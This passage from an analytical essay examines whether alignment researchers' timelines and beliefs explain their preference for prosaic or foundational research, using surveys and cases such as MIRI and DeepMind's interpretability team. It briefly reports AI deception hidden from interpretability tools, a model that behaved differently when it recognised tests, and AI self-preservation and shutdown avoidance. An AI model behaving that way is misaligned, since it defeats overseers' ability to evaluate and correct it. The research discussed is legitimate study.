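The 2026 summit organisers split some answers by timeline, but those answers were about spending on different risks, not different kinds of alignment research.

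A more recent poll has the same limitation. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put a series of statements to 14 researchers and to visitors to an effective altruism forum. In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84% of the forum voters agreed that deceptive AIs could hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The researchers were almost evenly divided, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5.

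A belief like this should affect how much someone values interpretability, perhaps more directly than a timeline would. If AE Studio's respondents had shared the forum voters' view, many would have favoured a method they expected to fail against the most dangerous models. But the two surveys reached different people, and CaML did not report whether people who held this belief favoured different research. By one commenter's count, about half of CaML's panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering.

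Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers liked interpretability and evaluations because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. If so, this preference has little to do with forecasts of AGI. But AE Studio has an interest in this interpretation, since it pursues neglected approaches that it says would mostly count as theory.

### Patience and support for theory

The one published correlation with support for theory comes from questions about money. AE Studio used part of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which asks people to choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later. Psychologists summarise the choices with a discount rate, *k*, in the formula

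V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is what a sum A is worth to someone today if it arrives in D days. Someone who is indifferent between $50 today and $75 in 50 days has a *k* of 0.01. More impatient people have a higher *k*.

Respondents with a higher discount rate (*k*) tended to give theory more support (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). Berg and colleagues call the correlation moderate, but *k* accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory (0.19² = 0.036). With about 125 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from barely above zero to about 0.35. More than 70% of respondents had extremely low discount rates, so the result may depend heavily on the fewer than 40 people who were more impatient.

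The p-value of 0.03 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey allowed so many possible correlations. It measured at least 12 traits: five of personality, three of moral outlook, and scores for risk-taking, discounting, self-control and concern for others. Pairing these with at least four groups of research directions gives at least 48 possible correlations. Even if none of the traits were really related to any of the groups, 48 independent tests would have a 77% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. Berg and colleagues called the project exploratory and recommended more tightly controlled follow-up experiments.

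The direction of the correlation is odd too. Impatient people favoured theory, though you might expect them to prefer research that is useful sooner. Berg and colleagues suggest that people who care less about the future may feel less urgency about alignment, and so be more open to work with no immediate use. That is possible, but *k* measures how someone values a delayed reward, not when they expect AGI, so a very patient person could expect it in 2027 or in 2075.

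Personality also predicted some opinions about research. Berg and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, to predict respondents' views on alignment from their trait scores, and it did significantly better than chance. Respondents' own self-control was the most useful score for predicting support for work on controlling AI's behaviour, such as removing deception or editing models. The effect may still be small, and the ranking of scores doesn't show causation. But if temperament influences both people's beliefs about AI and the research they enjoy, a correlation between belief and method wouldn't show that one led to the other.

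### The comparison nobody has published

AE Studio's anonymised survey data are public in the *alignment survey dashboard*, a code repository that also includes a tool for filtering respondents and comparing groups. A researcher could compare support for theory between people who expected AGI within five years and people who did not, then repeat this with the question about being on track. No published analysis seems to relate either question to support for theory.

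With 125 people and the usual 5% threshold, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 between beliefs about timelines and the research people favour. At that strength, one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. If these beliefs largely determined which research people favoured, the correlation should be much stronger, so finding none would be evidence against the belief explanation.

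A positive result would be harder to interpret, partly because the timeline question has a single cut-off. Respondents also rated what was promising for the field, which can differ from what they do themselves. For example, a theorist might think that most newcomers should work on evaluations because few people are suited to theory.

The word "promising" also combines how much a problem matters with how likely work on it is to succeed. *Expert Survey* (2025) separates the two by asking researchers from industry, academia and civil society to rate 105 areas of technical research for both importance and tractability. A theory problem could score high for importance and low for tractability, a difference that a single rating would hide. Comparing ratings like these with each person's timeline would show whether people with different forecasts disagree about what matters or about what is feasible.

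### Beliefs and joining the field

Among AI researchers in general, those who expect AGI earlier tend to be more interested in doing alignment research. Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them in early 2022 and described this pattern in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Few interviewees worried about AI risk unless they thought AGI would happen at all.

When Gates asked interviewees what would get them to work on alignment, however, they mostly wanted to hear about projects close to their interests and skills. Beliefs about timelines might therefore influence whether someone joins the field, while training might determine which camp they join. A machine-learning researcher who becomes worried about AGI can move into prosaic work fairly easily, but might have to learn a lot of new mathematics to do foundational research. Gates's interviews can't test this, because only three of the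 97 people already worked on alignment.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety researchers with other AI experts. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these five:

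| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

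Field's percentages fit only eight safety researchers among the 86 people who stated their job. The group's nine averages are all multiples of one seventh, so the averages probably come from seven people. If one of the seven had switched from "agree" to "strongly disagree" on a statement, the group's average would have fallen by 0.43. But one or two people could not have produced the gap of more than 1.6 points between safety researchers and academics on turning AIs off.

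Safety researchers leaned towards thinking that existing paradigms can produce AGI, and the other experts leaned against it. This could be because belief in paradigm continuity brought people into safety work, or because safety researchers picked up the belief from colleagues. Field put all safety researchers into one group, so the survey can't show whether prosaic alignment researchers hold this belief more strongly than foundational ones.

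### Two outlooks on AI

Field found that answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected AIs to try to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. People with the tool outlook also tended to want AGI sooner. On timelines, Field asked when people should build AGI, so the answers are preferences, not forecasts.

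The clusters are sets of answers that tended to go together, which is a weaker finding than two separate groups of people. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At that strength, plenty of people can hold one belief without the other. For example, someone might think that advanced AI will resist being switched off and also that governments will keep it in check.

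Respondents who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the idea that AIs with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The more familiar respondents were with it, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, or supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

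Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, though worried people also have more reason to read it. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This doesn't support the idea that exposure creates concern, but a few minutes of reading can't reproduce years of study.

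Field compares the results with machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from existing systems, and a philosophical one, which reasons about the limit of very advanced systems. This seems close to the distinction between prosaic and foundational research. People with the agent outlook were less likely to hold engineering jobs, and the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about empirical machine learning. But a researcher can see AI as an uncontrollable agent and train language models every day for that reason, as many people who work on AI control presumably do.

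### Dates and risk among forecasters

The closest test of whether timelines explain risk estimates is a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2023. The project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

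At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. After participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

The concerned group put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at 88%, and the sceptics put it at 90%. Powerful AI here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. So the sceptics were not assuming that AI would stay weak this century. But the groups may still have expected powerful AI decades apart, because someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2090 could both answer 90%.

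The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace people as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found this question hard to interpret, since it might include futures in which people defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent them. Even so, the 405-year gap suggests that the groups disagreed much more about what powerful AI would do to the world than about whether it would come this century.

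The two groups gave much closer estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Severe harm included extinction, a 50% fall in population, and very low human well-being. The groups disagreed about catastrophe by 2100 partly because the sceptics spread the danger over many centuries.

Forecasts about the next few years explained little of the disagreement between concerned participants and sceptics. Participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic by only about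 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The most informative question for each group was whether people they already agreed with would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah would halve their risk estimates by 2030. The median concerned participant thought this was 20% likely and would cut their own estimate from 25% to 6% if it happened. Soares comes from the best-known foundational organisation, while Nanda and Shah work on existing models, so this single list of authorities included researchers from both camps.

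Rosenberg and colleagues sorted people by how worried they were about AI, not by research method, so their study doesn't compare alignment camps either. But they noticed that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Both groups thought there was a 5% chance that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Such a solution would cut the median concerned participant's risk estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Someone who trusts long theoretical arguments might both worry more about AI and find foundational research more worthwhile, so belief and method could go together even if neither caused the other.

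## Whether research plans change when beliefs change

If the belief explanation is right, researchers should also have changed their minds before they changed their work. Testing this requires records of the same people's and organisations' beliefs and methods at two or more dates.

### Why one survey can't show what came first

The camps' timelines could differ because people came to agree with their colleagues after joining them. Richard Ngo gives an example of such influence in *What just happened?*, his history of how alignment research became entangled with the AI companies. He once voted strongly against a post about the field's reluctance to criticise those companies, and now thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. Survey answers wouldn't show that an opinion had been formed this way.

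Groups may also hire people who already agree with them, as Conjecture may have done. MIRI (2024) describes itself as a place for people who "share a loose set of intuitions" about the dangers of smarter-than-human AI.

Training and taste can also determine a person's method. One early contributor to agent foundations, commenting on the previous post in Ngo's series, *What just happened*, doubted that the field has much connection to the AI that companies are building now, and gave "I just love doing it" as the reason for working on it. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, another theorist says that an extra person would do more good by slowing AI down than by joining the field. This theorist works on agent foundations anyway, partly because theory is one of their strengths and partly because of a wider view of how the future will go.

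Dated records help, but their writers may be rationalising. Ngo argues that the future could go in so many ways that people under pressure can always find a scenario in which their preferred work matters. In the decision rule, this means they can choose the probabilities after choosing the method. Another commenter on his series added that evidence about consequences keeps changing, so people can mistake a convenient change of mind for a response to evidence, even in themselves.

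The table lists six reasonably well-documented cases. If the belief explanation is right, people who come to expect AGI sooner, or by today's methods, will move towards prosaic work, and people who come to think alignment is harder will move towards foundational work.

| Case | Change in belief | Change in method | Predicted direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2015–2017 | AGI before 2035 looked moderately more likely | From mostly theory to theory plus code experiments | Partly |
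| MIRI's Agent Foundations team, 2017–2022 | MIRI's staff as a whole came to expect AGI sooner | None recorded | No |
| MIRI, 2020–2023 | Less hope of solving alignment in time, more hope of government action | From technical research to policy and communication | No, it left both camps' research |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2024–2025 | Less hope of reverse-engineering whole networks | From reverse engineering to practical tasks on current models | Yes, but timelines were not the main reason |
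| Paul Christiano, from 2013 | More weight on AGI from known methods | From theory of agents to training language models | Yes |
| Richard Ngo, from 2022 | More convinced that AGI would come from neural networks | From governance and forecasting to agent foundations | No, the reverse |

### Shorter timelines at MIRI

MIRI's change of plan in 2017 comes closest to a clear example of a change in beliefs leading to a change in research plans. MIRI reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that its researchers, on average, gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. One reason was AlphaGo, which had used fairly general methods and a lot of computing power to go within months from losing to the weakest professional Go players to beating the best. MIRI's researchers concluded that AI might need fewer conceptual breakthroughs than they had thought.

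MIRI then gave two reasons why shorter timelines should change its research, one for each term of the decision rule. Some lines of work would no longer produce results in time, and AGI now seemed more likely to resemble current machine learning.

MIRI did change its research, exploring new directions and looking for software engineers to test ideas quickly. Soares also forecast the year's results on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). Logical uncertainty, grouped with a related problem, had scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016, but he predicted 2 for 2017, partly because of how many hours researchers would spend on it. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) confirmed a significant shift towards work better suited to code experiments, though agent foundations remained a major focus.

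MIRI published its agenda on machine-learning systems in 2016, before it announced the new timelines, and it acknowledged that it had already been moving in these directions "for various reasons". Shorter timelines made it move faster. MIRI took up experiments but kept its view of how hard alignment was, and it did not join the prosaic camp because it still wanted a replacement for gradient descent.

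In 2017, MIRI's researchers collectively thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. When MIRI polled most of them in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, but one answer of 52 years pulled it up. Yet MIRI says its Agent Foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, although MIRI made no effort to expand it.

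If timelines largely determined method, you would expect such slow theoretical work to shrink. But the 2023 poll covered MIRI's researchers generally, so the theorists may have kept longer timelines than their colleagues. MIRI's staff had also changed since 2017, and the poll used Metaculus's definition of AGI, while the earlier estimate may have used a different one.

### Pessimism that led to policy work

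MIRI's next change of plans is harder to explain by a change in beliefs. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone.

As MIRI became more pessimistic about alignment, it turned to policy rather than putting more into foundational research. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its existing research on a smaller scale and writing up its views. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to MIRI becoming more pessimistic that people would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI for a very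 long time. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) states the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide.

The dates suggest that the second belief mattered more. MIRI's leaders had been very pessimistic about technical work for more than two years before they turned to policy. The public response to ChatGPT and to warnings about AI was new in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, spoke publicly about the danger, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction risk. GPT-4 also made some MIRI staff think that developers might need few or no new ideas to build a dangerous AGI.

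Part of that new hope came from MIRI's own campaigning. Yudkowsky gave a widely heard podcast interview in February 2023 and published an article in *TIME* in March. MIRI was pleasantly surprised by the reactions and cited them as a reason to campaign more. So it had started to change its method before it was confident the new one would work, and the results changed its beliefs.

MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because every other plan looked worse. An option with a 2% chance of success is worth choosing if the alternatives have a 1% chance and take the same resources. By the same reasoning, someone could become much more pessimistic about alignment and stay in technical research, as long as they had become just as pessimistic about governments.

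One defender of the strategy said in the comments that they would have been "much less gung-ho" about government intervention if they had thought alignment research might succeed in time. This is some evidence that beliefs affected the choice of strategy. But other people at MIRI drew different conclusions from similar evidence. Lisa Thiergart, for example, added a dissent to the announcement. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She also expected more from persuading AI companies' decision-makers than from winning substantial regulation within three years.

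Another commenter saw the same lack of progress and wanted more foundational research. In the commenter's view, perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic concepts. Physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they shared a mistaken assumption about absolute rest. The commenter thought that a stuck field needs people with different ideas, and that such people could solve the technical problem within ten years.

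Yudkowsky and Soares went furthest in the other direction, believing people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would rather people enhance human cognition first, for example by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Their extreme pessimism about difficulty is a reason not to do either camp's research now.

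MIRI's first change of course was more dramatic than any of these. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into the problem, he decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. This change of belief does seem to have reversed MIRI's work, but it was about whether alignment was a problem at all, and both of today's camps agree that it is.

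### A team that gave up complete reverse engineering

Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to describe a larger model's internal activity using a few active components at a time, in the hope that each component corresponds to a concept. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains why it moved away from sparse autoencoders in 2025 and gave up the goal of fully reverse engineering models.

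At first the team measured progress by how accurately the components could reconstruct the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody could tell what a better score meant, so the researchers tested a prediction. If the components captured concepts, a classifier built from them should handle unfamiliar data better. The prediction turned out to be mostly false. The technique was good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but the team decided it did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

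Of the six cases, this one offers the best evidence that a belief changed before the method did, since the team can point to a failed prediction in between. The belief was about what a tool could do, not about when AGI would arrive or how it would be built.

Timelines played a part in the team's reasoning, since the researchers put enough probability on AGI within two to five years to favour work that would pay off by then. But they wrote that they would want quick feedback from experiments even if AGI were 20 years away, and that either reason alone would be enough to motivate some of their approach. They do not list a change in timelines among the developments that led to the pivot. Several prominent forecasters moved their AGI dates later during 2025, so a sudden shift to shorter timelines would have been unusual.

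The researchers expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's if AGI comes soon. This belief supported the pivot but had not changed. They accept that someone who expects AGI to be wildly different from language models would be less excited about their approach, and about nearly all other empirical safety work. The pivot therefore stayed within the prosaic camp, though it moved the team away from the kind of interpretability that Arb Research labels worst-case.

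The announcement also shows how a published explanation can differ from the original reasons for a change. It opens with the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never misbehaved in existing alignment tests because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers at Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This example could not have caused the change, because Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. Wiblin had interviewed Nanda in July, and the episode's description says that Nanda had already moved on from hoping to reverse-engineer models fully. The team does not claim that the example caused the change, and credits lessons from many projects. It adds that it now thinks the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to have more impact, which is different from the developments it lists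 as having prompted the pivot.

Other researchers looked at the same field and kept the old goal. A few days later, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that people had made plenty of progress towards simple and accurate accounts of the circuits inside networks. Nanda's team suspects taste explains some of this disagreement. It expects curiosity-driven research to be more common than its value warrants, because many researchers find it appealing. The team admits to a bias towards fancy techniques in its own work, and its members disagree about how much basic science to do.

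### Researchers who crossed between camps

According to Ngo, Christiano had started doing significant alignment research by 2013 and wrote several papers on agent foundations. He then developed his case for prosaic alignment and joined OpenAI, where he worked on training language models with human feedback. He published the argument in 2016, before most of the engineering work, and the work moved in the direction he had argued for. Both facts fit the explanation that his beliefs changed his research. But the belief was modest, since his case rested more on the high payoff of early work than on a confident forecast.

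Ngo also doubts that the argument had much influence on the engineering. Christiano had proposed combining many AI systems that imitate people, because he thought imitation was fairly safe. The papers that followed added reinforcement learning because it improved performance. Ngo thinks a far-sighted company interested only in capabilities would have done much the same work. He is a critic of the AI companies and a former employee of one, and Christiano has published his own justification for the research, but a theory can still lead someone to take a job without determining the work they do there.

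Christiano later changed method again. By 2021 his Alignment Research Center was doing theoretical work on worst-case problems. He still assumed that developers would train AI by gradient descent, so that assumption can't explain the second change.

Alex Turner also changed his research direction. Filan (2021) introduced him as a graduate student who analysed power mathematically, in terms of the range of goals an AI agent could achieve. Turner now works on Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. He came to wish he had stopped his work on power-seeking sooner, because he could not imagine anyone ever crediting it with solving alignment. By 2024 he also doubted much of the story in which misaligned AI takes over. His path fits the explanation that researchers change their plans when their beliefs about risk change, but he said he regretted the earlier work because of how little he thought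 it would help, and the record does not show whether he first doubted that work or the takeover story.

Ngo himself moved in roughly the opposite direction. He had been a research engineer at DeepMind, and in March 2022 he was working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI (Filan, 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). He is now an independent researcher in agent foundations, according to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He studies how smaller agents combine into larger ones, and how the larger ones then change the smaller ones' values.

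Ngo made this move without losing faith in neural networks. He thinks the idea of prosaic AGI has proved right, since AI is now much closer to AGI and nobody has learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence along the way. He wants to use a theory of agents to align AGI built from neural networks. In his view, MIRI and Christiano both overlooked this possibility because they treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building a different kind of AI from scratch. If he is right, believing in paradigm continuity gives a researcher no particular reason to leave theory. The early contributor to agent foundations does the same kind of work with nearly the opposite belief, seeing little connection between the field and current AI.

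### Changed beliefs, unchanged work

People who announce a change of plan are a poor sample for judging whether beliefs affect plans, because people who change their beliefs but not their plans rarely publish anything about it. Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers help with this problem, because Gates later asked them about both their beliefs and their actions. Few of them worked on alignment, so the results concern how readily AI researchers in general change their work.

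Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented some arguments for worrying about advanced AI and asked what the researcher thought. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new action in their work. So at least 30 people reported a lasting effect on their beliefs but no new action at work.

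The 13 people who seemed most likely to act had expressed some interest in long-term safety research during the interviews, usually with conditions attached. Eleven of them answered the follow-up question about action, and none reported any. All 12 people who did act had either said no to working on the problem or given no answer that Gates could classify.

One result does suggest that people change their beliefs before they change their actions. Of the 82 people who answered the follow-up, 19 had said in the interview that they had not changed their minds, and none of those 19 took new action. If the 12 people who did act had been spread randomly among the 82, this would happen only about 3% of the time. However, the analysis compared the answers in dozens of ways, and a few such patterns would appear by chance.

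The follow-up had no comparison group, and people may have given a friendly interviewer generous answers. It asked whether beliefs had changed but not in which direction, and "new actions" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a project. It also came early for the 38 PhD students among the 97, who can seldom change their research topic within six months. Some of them may have acted on their new beliefs only later, when they chose their next job.
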